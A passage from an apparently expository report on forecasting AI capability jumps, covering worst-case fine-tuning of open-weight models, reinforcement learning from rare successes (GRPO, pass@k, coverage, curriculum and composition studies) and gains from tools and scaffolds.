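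Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models, so their comparison probably exaggerates how far the fine-tuned gpt-oss exceeds what an attacker could already do with another model. A more equal comparison is between the released gpt-oss without a browser and the other released models. On most biology tests, at least one of the other models scored about as well as gpt-oss or better.

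Wallace and colleagues may also have underestimated the worst case for gpt-oss itself. They had limited training data, used simple software around the model, and did not try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on such filtering in models that specialise in proteins in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026). It concluded that filtering selectively weakened the targeted abilities but would not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. This result is less encouraging than the one O'Brien and colleagues obtained with language models, although the two kinds of model are very different.

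More recent releases have followed OpenAI's approach. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) describes tests of the company's Inkling and Inkling-Small models, which included worst-case fine-tuning and evaluations by four outside organisations. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling would make dangerous abilities easier to use, even if it did not increase them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) treats testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before any open-weight release.

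Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each new model with those already available can miss a gradual increase in risk, because a series of releases could each add only a little and together reach a dangerous level. Developers therefore also need to judge what a fine-tuned model can do in absolute terms.

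## Reinforcement learning when the starting model succeeds rarely

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning doesn't need someone to supply good answers if a program can check the model's attempts, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on code. But the model has to succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reward. During training, the model makes so many attempts that it can learn from successes too rare to show up in an ordinary test.

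### From a group of attempts to an update

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model makes a group of complete attempts, called rollouts, at the same question. A checker gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

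Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

If one rollout in 16 succeeds, the rewards have a mean of 0.0625 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so the success has an advantage of 3.9 and each failure has an advantage of −0.26. If eight succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. A lone success is therefore weighted almost four times as heavily as each of the eight.

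If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so an attempt that went wrong only in the last line counts the same as gibberish. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such a group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. A group in which every attempt succeeds contributes nothing either. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a training run that filtered out questions that produced either kind of group. The run also gave code partial credit for the share of tests it passed, so the model could learn from a group with no complete success.

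### Successes too rare for a test to find

A model that fails 128 attempts in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 2.3%, by the 3/n rule. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* treats tasks below this rate as impossible for a model, but a much lower rate can be enough for training.

Suppose a run uses 48 groups of 16 rollouts per step for 1,000 steps, or 768,000 attempts in total. If the model starts with a success rate of 1 in 100,000, the run will produce about eight successes on average even if the model never improves, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 2,000. An evaluator who gave the same starting model one attempt at each of 500 questions would have a 99.5% chance of seeing no successes.

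Nearly all of those successes would occur alone in their groups and get the large advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that each success doubles the success rate. The first takes 100,000 attempts on average, the second another 50,000 and the third another 25,000, so the model would be succeeding regularly after about 200,000. The success rate would seem stuck at zero for half that time and then rise very quickly.

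Real training may be less efficient. A success on one question helps with others only if they can be solved in a similar way. The checker also has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 100,000, about half of the early rewards will reinforce mistakes.

A model can also improve at a long task by practising its steps, because a modest gain on each step greatly raises success on the whole, as in the ten-step example. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* tested this idea by training Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations in purpose-built algebraic systems, then measuring their success on chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains correlated with the product of the success rates on the steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Testing the steps separately could therefore give an evaluator some warning even while a model fails every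 attempt at the whole task.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known early example of this kind of training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed the required format. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took a majority vote over several answers to each question.

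Each training step used 16 rollouts on each of 32 questions, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts. The run went through its questions only 1.6 times, so the model attempted each one about 26 times. Most of the improvement on AIME must therefore have come from habits that help with many questions. The model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Accuracy and response length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length.

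This was a large improvement, but the base model could already solve some AIME problems, with a score of 15.6%. That score didn't show how much better the model would become.

### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. They compared models before and after training using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They tested mathematics with Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from school problems to AIME. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics with images.

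The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models they started from generally overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

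Training can raise a model's average score on a single attempt but reduce the share of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one question on 10% of attempts and another on 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.1%. The average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%, but the base model has the higher pass@k from 14 attempts upwards. At 256 attempts, its pass@k is almost 100%, compared with 61% for the trained model.

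Yue and colleagues also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through a longer training run on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The table shows its scores on problems left out of training and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
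| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The base model's advantage at large k is less universal than the paper's abstract suggests. After 150 steps, the trained model was slightly ahead on MATH-500 even with 256 attempts, as were the models trained with each of the six algorithms Yue and colleagues compared. But these leads were about a point or less, while the gains on a single attempt were around 40 points. Nearly all the improvement was on problems the base model could already sometimes solve. Cai and colleagues found similar results with five starting models, including Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary training lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points.

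### Lucky guesses, leaked answers and short training

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one within 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. The curves looked similar on the remaining 18. They also read the successful solutions to the hardest of these. The base model's solutions contained valid reasoning on five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model's on four of six. These numbers are small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

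*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) describes a stricter score, which counts an attempt only if another language model also accepts the reasoning. Flawed solutions had inflated the ordinary pass@k scores, though even on the stricter measure the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes counting the problems that a model solves on at least a set share of its attempts, because pass@k at large k reflects lucky hits more than reliability. That count is a better measure of a model's usefulness, but evaluators who want early warning are looking for genuine successes even when they are rare.

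Leaked test answers are another concern, as they were in the experiments with random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that Qwen2.5 was pre-trained on material from MATH-500, AIME and similar benchmarks. If the base model had memorised some answers, its pass@k would overstate its ability to work them out. However, Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern with Llama, so leaks into Qwen's training data can't fully explain it.

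Reinforcement learning may fail to extend what a model can solve because the training is too short. NVIDIA tested this with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. It took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and trained it on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The run took about 16,000 GPU-hours. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from a reference copy, and NVIDIA periodically replaced that copy with a newer version so that the penalty would not halt progress. *Scaling Up RL* reports that single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. NVIDIA argued that long training on varied tasks can extend what a model is able to solve.

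Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested that claim on a much larger scale in *The Invisible Leash?*, which four of ProRL's developers co-authored. The team gave the starting model and the trained ones up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and up to 2,048 at most others, then compared the results question by question. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

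The trained model lost more questions than it gained partly because the starting model had already solved 2,563 of the 3,404, which left far fewer to gain than to lose. The trained model lost 6.8% of the solved questions and gained 5.7% of the unsolved ones. The starting model might also have solved some of the 48 gained questions with more attempts, since a model that fails 2,048 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1 in 700.

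The logic puzzles gave mixed results. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model was right on 96% of single attempts and the starting model on 12%, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. Wu and colleagues noticed that the starting model often gave answers in a form the checker didn't recognise, such as a fraction in the wrong notation, and corrected for this before comparing the models. Part of NVIDIA's original gain on the puzzles therefore probably came from learning the format.

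ProRL is therefore evidence that reinforcement learning can sometimes extend a model's reach, but such cases made up a small part of its improvement.

### Coverage and average loss

Pre-training loss can be a misleading shortcut for judging whether a model is ready for reinforcement learning, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Coverage Principle*. Success in repeated sampling depends on coverage, meaning whether the model gives good answers enough probability to appear within a realistic number of attempts. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) examines the related question of how the base model affects exploration, the search for successful attempts.

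Chen and colleagues define the coverage profile for N attempts as

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x) / p(y|x) ≥ N,

where x is a question, y is an answer drawn from a reference distribution π of good answers, and p is the model's distribution. A lower value is better. If each question has only one right answer, Cov_N is the share of questions on which the model gives that answer a probability of 1/N or less.

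Average loss can improve while coverage gets worse. Suppose an early version of a model gives every right answer a probability of 1%. Its average loss per answer is 4.6, and 1,000 attempts will almost certainly solve any question. A later version gives 90% of the right answers a probability of 50%, but the other 10% a probability of one in a million. Its average loss is only 2.0, yet Cov_1000 has risen from 0 to 10%, and 1,000 attempts are very unlikely to solve any of the questions in that 10%. The average still improves because the large gains on most questions outweigh the losses on the rest.

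Chen and colleagues saw this happen in models trained on a graph-reasoning task. Average loss improved throughout training, while coverage sometimes got worse. At large N, coverage also better predicted whether at least one of N attempts would succeed.

They prove that average loss does limit how bad coverage can be:

Cov_N ≤ D / log(N/e),

where D is the average loss on a whole answer in excess of the lowest possible loss. For the later model above, the bound is 34%, compared with a true value of 10%. For long answers, it soon becomes useless. A model with an excess loss of just 0.01 per token has a D of 10 on a 1,000-token solution, which puts the bound for 1,000 attempts above 100%. In the graph-reasoning experiments, the excess loss grew in proportion to the length of the answers, while coverage at the end of training hardly depended on it.

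The theory is strongest for picking the best of N attempts, for which Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient. They say the link between coverage and methods like GRPO is less well understood.

### What large-k sampling would have shown, and its cost

An evaluator who sampled the starting model many times could have anticipated most of the gains in these experiments. The second version of ProRL solved 2,436 questions, and the starting model had solved 98% of them with the same number of attempts. The starting model failed every attempt at the other 48, so an evaluator sampling on that scale would have had no warning that the trained model would solve them.

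Pass@k at large k is better for identifying which problems might become easy than for predicting the score after training. Qwen2.5-7B solved 69.1% of the held-out Omni-MATH problems within 256 attempts, but none of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared raised its single-attempt score above 28.3%, even in the longest run.

Detecting such rare successes also takes many attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at a rate of 1 in 100,000, an evaluator needs about 300,000 attempts, which is 39% of the 768,000 in the whole training run. The evaluator can spread these over many similar questions, but measuring each question separately takes far more. Wu and colleagues made 8,192 attempts at each of 1,547 mathematics questions, or 12.7 million for the starting model alone, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. The starting model's answers averaged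 about 10,400 tokens, so the total was roughly 130 billion tokens. Generating that many is manageable with a model of 1.5 billion parameters but very expensive with a leading one.

Even 300,000 attempts without a success would not rule out a later jump. If the true success rate were one in a million, a training run as long as R1-Zero's would still produce about five successes.

Calculating coverage directly could avoid much of this sampling, but Chen and colleagues point out that this is generally impossible because nobody knows the true distribution of good answers. It is possible when a stronger model serves as the reference and its developer can read its probabilities. No such reference exists for an ability that no existing model has, so an evaluator has to rely on sampling and an accurate checker.

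## Reinforcement learning when the starting model never succeeds

A model learns nothing from pass-fail rewards while all its attempts fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the base model. But some models go from no observed successes to near-perfect scores when the developer changes the reward or the mix of training problems.

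### An invented puzzle language

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wanted a task that no language model could have seen in pre-training. They built DELTA, a collection of programming problems, and based part of it on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a string of coloured tape. A factory can remove colours from the front of the tape, add colours to the end, and route the robot according to the colour at the front. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing these factories, explained it in the prompt, and wrote new puzzles for it.

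The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. It had 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The starting model was Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters. It solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Even 12,800 failures across the test puzzles would be compatible with an average success rate of up to about 0.02%.

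Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles. When the model earned a reward only for passing every test, it made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded it for the share of tests it passed. The model improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of its attempts were complete solutions. They then switched back to the pass-fail reward. For about 450 steps, the model solved less than 1% of puzzles. Its success rate then climbed suddenly, and the trained model solved the whole family of puzzles.

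The partial-credit stage seems to have made complete solutions common enough to appear during pass-fail training. At a success rate of 0.01%, the 768 attempts in each step would produce one complete solution about every 13 steps. The tests also provided information about the puzzles that a pass-fail reward would not have, so the result is better evidence of teaching than of elicitation.

Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another family, showed the same plateau and jump on HAS. Qwen3-4B-Instruct did too on a related family of puzzles, although its performance collapsed when training continued. Sun and colleagues made the jump come sooner by reusing earlier successful attempts, but the model then took longer to reach its best performance. Showing the model which tests it had failed also brought the jump forward, but made training less stable.

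### What the partial-credit score foretold

A developer tracking the share of tests passed would have seen it rise long before the model solved many puzzles. The share also rose modestly on PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, but then it levelled off, and the model never solved a PREPEND puzzle during training. A developer could therefore tell from the early rise that the model could learn something about the puzzles, but not whether it would ever solve them.

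The rate of complete solutions might have distinguished the two cases, but at 0.01% a developer would need about 30,000 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing one. Partial credit also rose only after training had begun, so an evaluator with only the starting model could not have used the rise as a warning.

Partial credit can also reward changes that bring a model no closer to a solution. Suppose a puzzle's tests include equal numbers of robots to accept and to reject. A factory that accepts every robot passes half the tests without reading any tape. If a model replaces a factory that fails every test with this one, its score rises by 50 percentage points, but it may be no closer to recognising a sequence.

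The difficulty of the practice problems did not predict success either. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced the partial-credit stage with easier puzzles. After training on basic puzzles, one copy of the model practised REGEX puzzles, which involve matching repeated colour patterns, and another practised COMPR puzzles, which treat the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. The two families were about equally difficult for existing models. The copy that practised REGEX then mastered HAS almost completely, while the other copy's success rate stayed low. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to pattern detection, which both REGEX and HAS require.

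### How far the new skills transferred

The HAS test puzzles were new, but of the same kind as the training puzzles. To measure wider transfer, Sun and colleagues used another task, BouncingSim, in which the model writes a program to calculate where a bouncing ball will be at a given time. The starting model could already solve some of the easiest problems, so training used pass-fail rewards from the beginning. Success on the training problems stayed near zero for about 200 steps, then jumped to about 70%.

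The trained model solved 70–85% of new problems at the training difficulty, 50–75% at the next level, 15–50% at medium difficulty, and under 10% of hard problems. On problems that combined two features it had practised separately, such as gravity and a moving container, its score rose from close to zero to 60–70%. A developer who tested only the kinds of problem used in training would have missed this second jump. The model still scored close to zero on problems that required a different approach, such as setting up a perfectly repeating path.

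### Easy problems that make harder ones learnable

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for such plateaus and jumps. It studies problems where a model must apply L instructions in the right order and gets a reward only if the final answer is right. The model, a simplified one-layer transformer, can already carry out any single instruction but has to learn which one to use at each step.

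Let Δ be the probability the model gives to the correct next step, minus the probability it gives to an unrelated wrong one. Under the conditions of their proof, the model solves a problem of length L with a probability of about Δ^L, apart from lucky guesses. The learning signal, meaning how strongly training pushes the model towards choosing the right instruction, is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ).

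The table shows this quantity for three lengths. For simplicity, it uses the same Δ for all three, although in the theory each step is also harder in longer problems.

| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 0.00000000000001 |
| 0.7 | 0.050 | 0.0014 | 0.00000003 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |

A model that starts with Δ = 0.5 gets almost no signal from 45-step problems. If the training data also includes 5-step and 15-step problems, the model learns from the 5-step problems first, which raises Δ enough for it to learn from the 15-step ones. Those raise Δ further, until the model can learn from the 45-step problems. Huang and colleagues prove that beyond a critical length, the initial signal shrinks exponentially with problem length. Supervised training that corrects every step doesn't have this barrier.

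The gaps between difficulty levels determine whether progress is steady. As the model masters the short problems, 1 − Δ shrinks and it learns less from them. If the next problems are only moderately longer, their signal becomes strong before the old one fades. If they are much longer, the model goes through a period in which it learns very little from the short problems and almost nothing from the long ones. Its performance plateaus, then improves rapidly once it starts to solve the long problems.

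During the plateau, the pass-fail scores on both lengths barely change, but Δ continues to rise. A likelihood score for individual steps could therefore reveal progress that the pass-fail scores miss, as the internal measures did in supervised grokking. To calculate it, an evaluator would need to know the correct steps.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory by training two Qwen models to multiply pairs of numbers with the same number of digits, rewarding only exact answers. When trained on a single length, the 1.5-billion-parameter model exceeded 90% accuracy on three- and four-digit numbers within 100 steps, but on five-digit numbers its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. The 4-billion-parameter model learned to multiply four-, five- and six-digit numbers in separate runs, and its skill carried over to numbers of up to nine digits.

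They also trained both models on mixtures of lengths. The mixtures with small gaps contained every length from three to nine digits for the smaller model, and 4, 6 and 10 digits for the larger one. Each length started to improve soon after the one before it, and the models eventually learned to solve some of the longest problems. The mixtures with large gaps contained 3, 6 and 9 digits for the smaller model, and 4, 10 and 18 for the larger one. In these mixtures, accuracy on the middle length went through a long plateau, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero throughout. The gaps in difficulty are larger than the gaps in length, because long multiplication takes nine single-digit products for three-digit numbers but 36 for six-digit numbers.

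The smaller model failed to learn five-digit multiplication when trained only on that task, but learned it when the training data covered the full range of problems. Testing the starting model alone could not have shown whether it would learn the task, because that depended on which other problems the developer included.

The runs with large gaps support the predicted long plateaus more strongly than the predicted later jumps, because performance on the longest problems never improved. It isn't clear whether more training would have changed this. The theory also covers only differences in length, while hard problems in practice may require knowledge or methods that easy ones don't.

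### Single steps and long chains

Practising single steps can make long chains solvable because, as in the ten-step example, the success rates of the steps multiply. With five independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 30% to 70% raises the rate for the whole chain from 0.24% to 16.8%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* trained models only on single operations. Of the chains that a starting model had failed on all 128 attempts, 22.6% then reached a success rate of at least 12.5%, with an average of about 60%. Some Llama and Gemma models also became worse at single operations they had previously done well, which an evaluator could not have predicted from their earlier scores.

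Good performance on single steps can also lead an evaluator to expect too much. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of 25 functions that transform text strings, each with a meaningless name such as "func_16". The model then had to work out the result of applying several functions in a row, without seeing their definitions.

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%. If the steps were independent, the model should then have solved about 81% of two-function chains and 73% of three-function chains. It solved fewer than 25% of the two-function chains and almost none of the three-function chains, so it had not learned to chain the functions reliably.

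Yuan and colleagues trained another copy of the model on two-function chains and tested it on functions that had not appeared in those chains. It solved 64% of two-function chains. Its accuracy also rose on chains longer than any it had trained on, from 5% to about 30% for three functions and from 1% to 15% for four. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the same two-function problems reached only 15% on two-function chains and at most 2.6% on three-function chains.

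Part of the new skill transferred to Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. A model that already had the basic Countdown skills was trained to chain text functions, but it never practiced combining Countdown steps. After this training, it solved 35% of Countdown problems at the third difficulty level.

Other researchers have also found that practising skills separately may not be enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% accuracy on the individual mathematical skills they had practised, but failed in almost all cases when a problem required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills helped much less with combined tasks.

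A model may even need to see some combined examples before reinforcement learning begins. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems greatly improved models' results if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Without those chains it had no effect, even though the models could solve the separate parts. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues' Llama model already solved 5% of three-function chains before it practised chaining, so reinforcement learning had some successes to build on.

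The order in which skills develop could still provide a warning. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) followed a small transformer as it learned to simplify strings of symbols. Training first made the single steps more reliable, then combined them into valid shortcuts that the model reused. Whether the shortcuts appeared depended on whether pre-training had organised the single steps into procedures. In a separate test on simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B after training found valid short solutions within 16 attempts, while before training it rarely found any within 1,024.

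Measuring single steps in these starting models would have shown which long problems they might learn to solve, but not which ones they would. Testing the shortest chains as well would help. If a model does well on single steps but much worse on two-step chains than its single-step scores predict, it probably has trouble chaining steps together. A little training on short chains may then improve its performance on longer ones too.

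### Predicting which runs will succeed

In one small artificial world, researchers could predict from the starting model how likely a training run was to produce a jump. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on 9 million text games. In these games, a familiar tool usually removes an obstacle, such as a key for a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After the key has failed twice, switching to the hammer is more likely to work than trying the key again, but the researchers could make such switches as rare as one in 23,000 decisions in the training games.

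They then used reinforcement learning to see whether the models would learn to switch. In 53 of 210 runs with different settings, the model learned to switch on all nine obstacles tested. In 138 it learned to switch on none, and in only 19 on some. In one run, the model learned to use the right tool on an obstacle where it had never tried that tool during reinforcement learning.

The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups of attempts with at least one success from switching. The researchers calculated this by summing pass@k over all the groups in a run, where k is the group size and only successes from switching count. One run in ten learned to switch when the expected number was about 10, half did when it was 35, and nine in ten did when it was 80.

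If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds by switching, a run with 6,400 groups of 16 attempts will have, on average, about 10 groups with a success. A run four times as long will average about 41, so it is more likely than not to succeed. A test of 1,000 attempts would most likely show no successes.

The count also predicted the effect of longer training. When switches made up one in 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then trained models four and eight times as long at the one-in-232 level, and 15 of 20 runs succeeded, compared with a prediction of 15.1. A failed run was therefore weak evidence that a model could not learn to switch. In another experiment, they continued training models from failed runs, and 21 of 30 then learned to switch.

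This is a real advance warning, but it depended on unusual knowledge of the task. The researchers knew which action the model needed to learn, and the game had few enough valid actions that they could calculate its probability exactly, even at one in 100,000. Most tasks have too many possible solutions for such a calculation. The figure of 35 groups is also specific to this game and training method, and a lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer raised it two- to threefold. The models had at most 85 million parameters. The researchers wanted to try the method on OLMo-3-7B, but the model couldn't yet play whole games reliably enough.

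### Successes that do not lead to learning

A model can find correct answers during training and still not learn from them. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied mathematics problems that a starting model solved on less than 10% of attempts. They called a problem unlearnable if the model found correct answers to it during training but still solved it on less than 10% of attempts at the end. They did each training run three times and counted a problem as learned or unlearnable only if the result was the same in all three.

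| Starting model | Learned | Unlearnable | No correct answer in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The models learned the remaining problems in some runs but not in others. For all three models, a large share of the hard problems stayed unsolved despite occasional correct answers. An evaluator who treated every rare success as a sign of a coming jump would therefore raise many false alarms.

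Chen and colleagues tried the obvious remedies, but none eliminated the gap between the learned and unlearnable problems. They sampled more attempts and reused old successes so that every problem had one correct answer in each group of eight. They also removed limits on how far training could change the model, and fine-tuned it on correct solutions from another source.

Part of the reason may be that many correct answers came from bad reasoning. In one example, a model calculated the area of an irrelevant square, multiplied it by an unjustified factor of one eighth, and got the correct volume of 32. Rewarding such an answer reinforces a method that won't work on other problems. Among correct answers, GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning lower on the unlearnable problems than on the learned ones, and the difference grew during training.

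Chen and colleagues also compared how training on each problem would change the model's weights. The changes for easy problems were similar to one another, so learning one helped with the rest. The changes for unlearnable problems had little in common with those for any other problem. When the researchers broke the unlearnable problems into simpler parts, the models learned the parts but still failed the original problems. This is a failure of composition in ordinary mathematics, where the parts are less clearly defined than Yuan's functions.

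Chen and colleagues calculated the similarity measure on the starting model, so it could help predict which problems a model will fail to learn. But the measure requires correct answers, which they obtained by sampling each problem 1,000 times, so it can't be used when the model never succeeds. They also found higher similarity in models given extra training on 20 billion tokens between pre-training and reinforcement learning, but did not test whether the extra training made the unlearnable problems learnable.

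### From small models to frontier training

The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. The strongest evidence comes from artificial tasks with perfect checkers and hundreds of very similar problems. These conditions make it easier to show that a model has learned something new, but they also make learning easier, because a method that solves one HAS puzzle will probably solve the others.

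The problem of all-zero groups and the arithmetic of long chains don't depend on model size. DELTA shows that a model can fail all 128 attempts at a task and still learn to solve it through reinforcement learning. The specific numbers, such as a plateau of 450 steps, a requirement of 35 successful groups or a safe gap of two digits, would probably differ with another model, task or training method.

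It is hard to predict whether frontier training would produce more of these jumps or fewer. A large, varied set of problems may contain many intermediate levels of difficulty, which should make progress steadier under Huang and colleagues' theory. But Sun and colleagues point out that the model practises each hard problem less often in a large mixture, which could prolong the plateau. Average scores would also hide a jump on a small group of hard problems.

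A trial run is a more direct test of whether reinforcement learning will work than measuring the starting model, and it is practical for a small model. Each 1,000-step DELTA run took about three days on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. But a failed trial is only weak evidence that other training methods would fail. The model that eventually solved every HAS puzzle had made no progress with pass-fail rewards alone, and practising COMPR puzzles first had not been enough either.

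## Tools, scaffolds and more computation at run time

Developers usually run a language model inside a *scaffold*, the software that supplies its prompts, memory and tools and determines when it stops. A better scaffold, a new tool or more computation at run time can let the model succeed at a task it consistently failed before, without any change to its weights.

### One blocked step

Suppose a task has eleven steps. A model has a 95% chance of completing each of ten steps but can't do the other one, perhaps because it requires running a program and the model has no way to do so. Its chance of finishing the task is zero. If a developer adds a tool that raises its chance of completing the blocked step to 95%, its chance of finishing the task rises to 0.95^11, or 57%.

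Whether a partial-credit score gives warning of this jump depends on where the blocked step comes. The table shows the average number of steps the model completes before it first fails.

| Position of the blocked step | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 8.2 |
| Sixth | 4.3 | 8.2 |
| Last | 7.6 | 8.2 |

When the blocked step comes first, the model scores zero even if it can do all the other steps, and improving on those steps doesn't change its score. An earlier model that managed each of the ten steps only half the time would also score zero, but the same tool would raise its success rate to just 0.1%.

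Likelihood scores on written answers don't test the tool, because the evaluator supplies the solution and the model runs nothing. If the solution includes the program's output, the evaluator has already done the step the model needs the tool for. Adding the tool doesn't change the score, because the weights and the text stay the same.

An evaluator who knows which step is blocked can do that step by hand and let the model continue. In the example, the model would then finish the task 60% of the time, which is roughly the success rate it would have with a good tool.

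### Early estimates

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues converted them into training compute in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They took a model trained with compute C, looked up its score with an enhancement such as a tool, and estimated the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to match it. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For instance, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter version without them on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests. The larger model had used 26 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 26.

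Asking a model to write out its reasoning produced a gain of a factor of about 9 on some tests. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, gained a factor of more than 20 on facts and mathematics, but nothing on translation, although it had a translation tool. An elaborate agent built on GPT-3.5 was better at programming than GPT-4 with a simple prompt, a gain of a factor of more than 10, but it used about 80 times as much computation per problem. When an enhancement required fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training.

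Davidson and colleagues relied on results from other papers, and many of their figures are lower bounds. They also found smaller gains from written reasoning in more recent models. A blocked step is a more serious problem, because C′ doesn't exist if no amount of extra training would let a model succeed without the tool. For this reason, they gave no figure for agents that ran chemistry experiments or played Minecraft, which a bare language model can't do, and their measure leaves out such jumps from zero.

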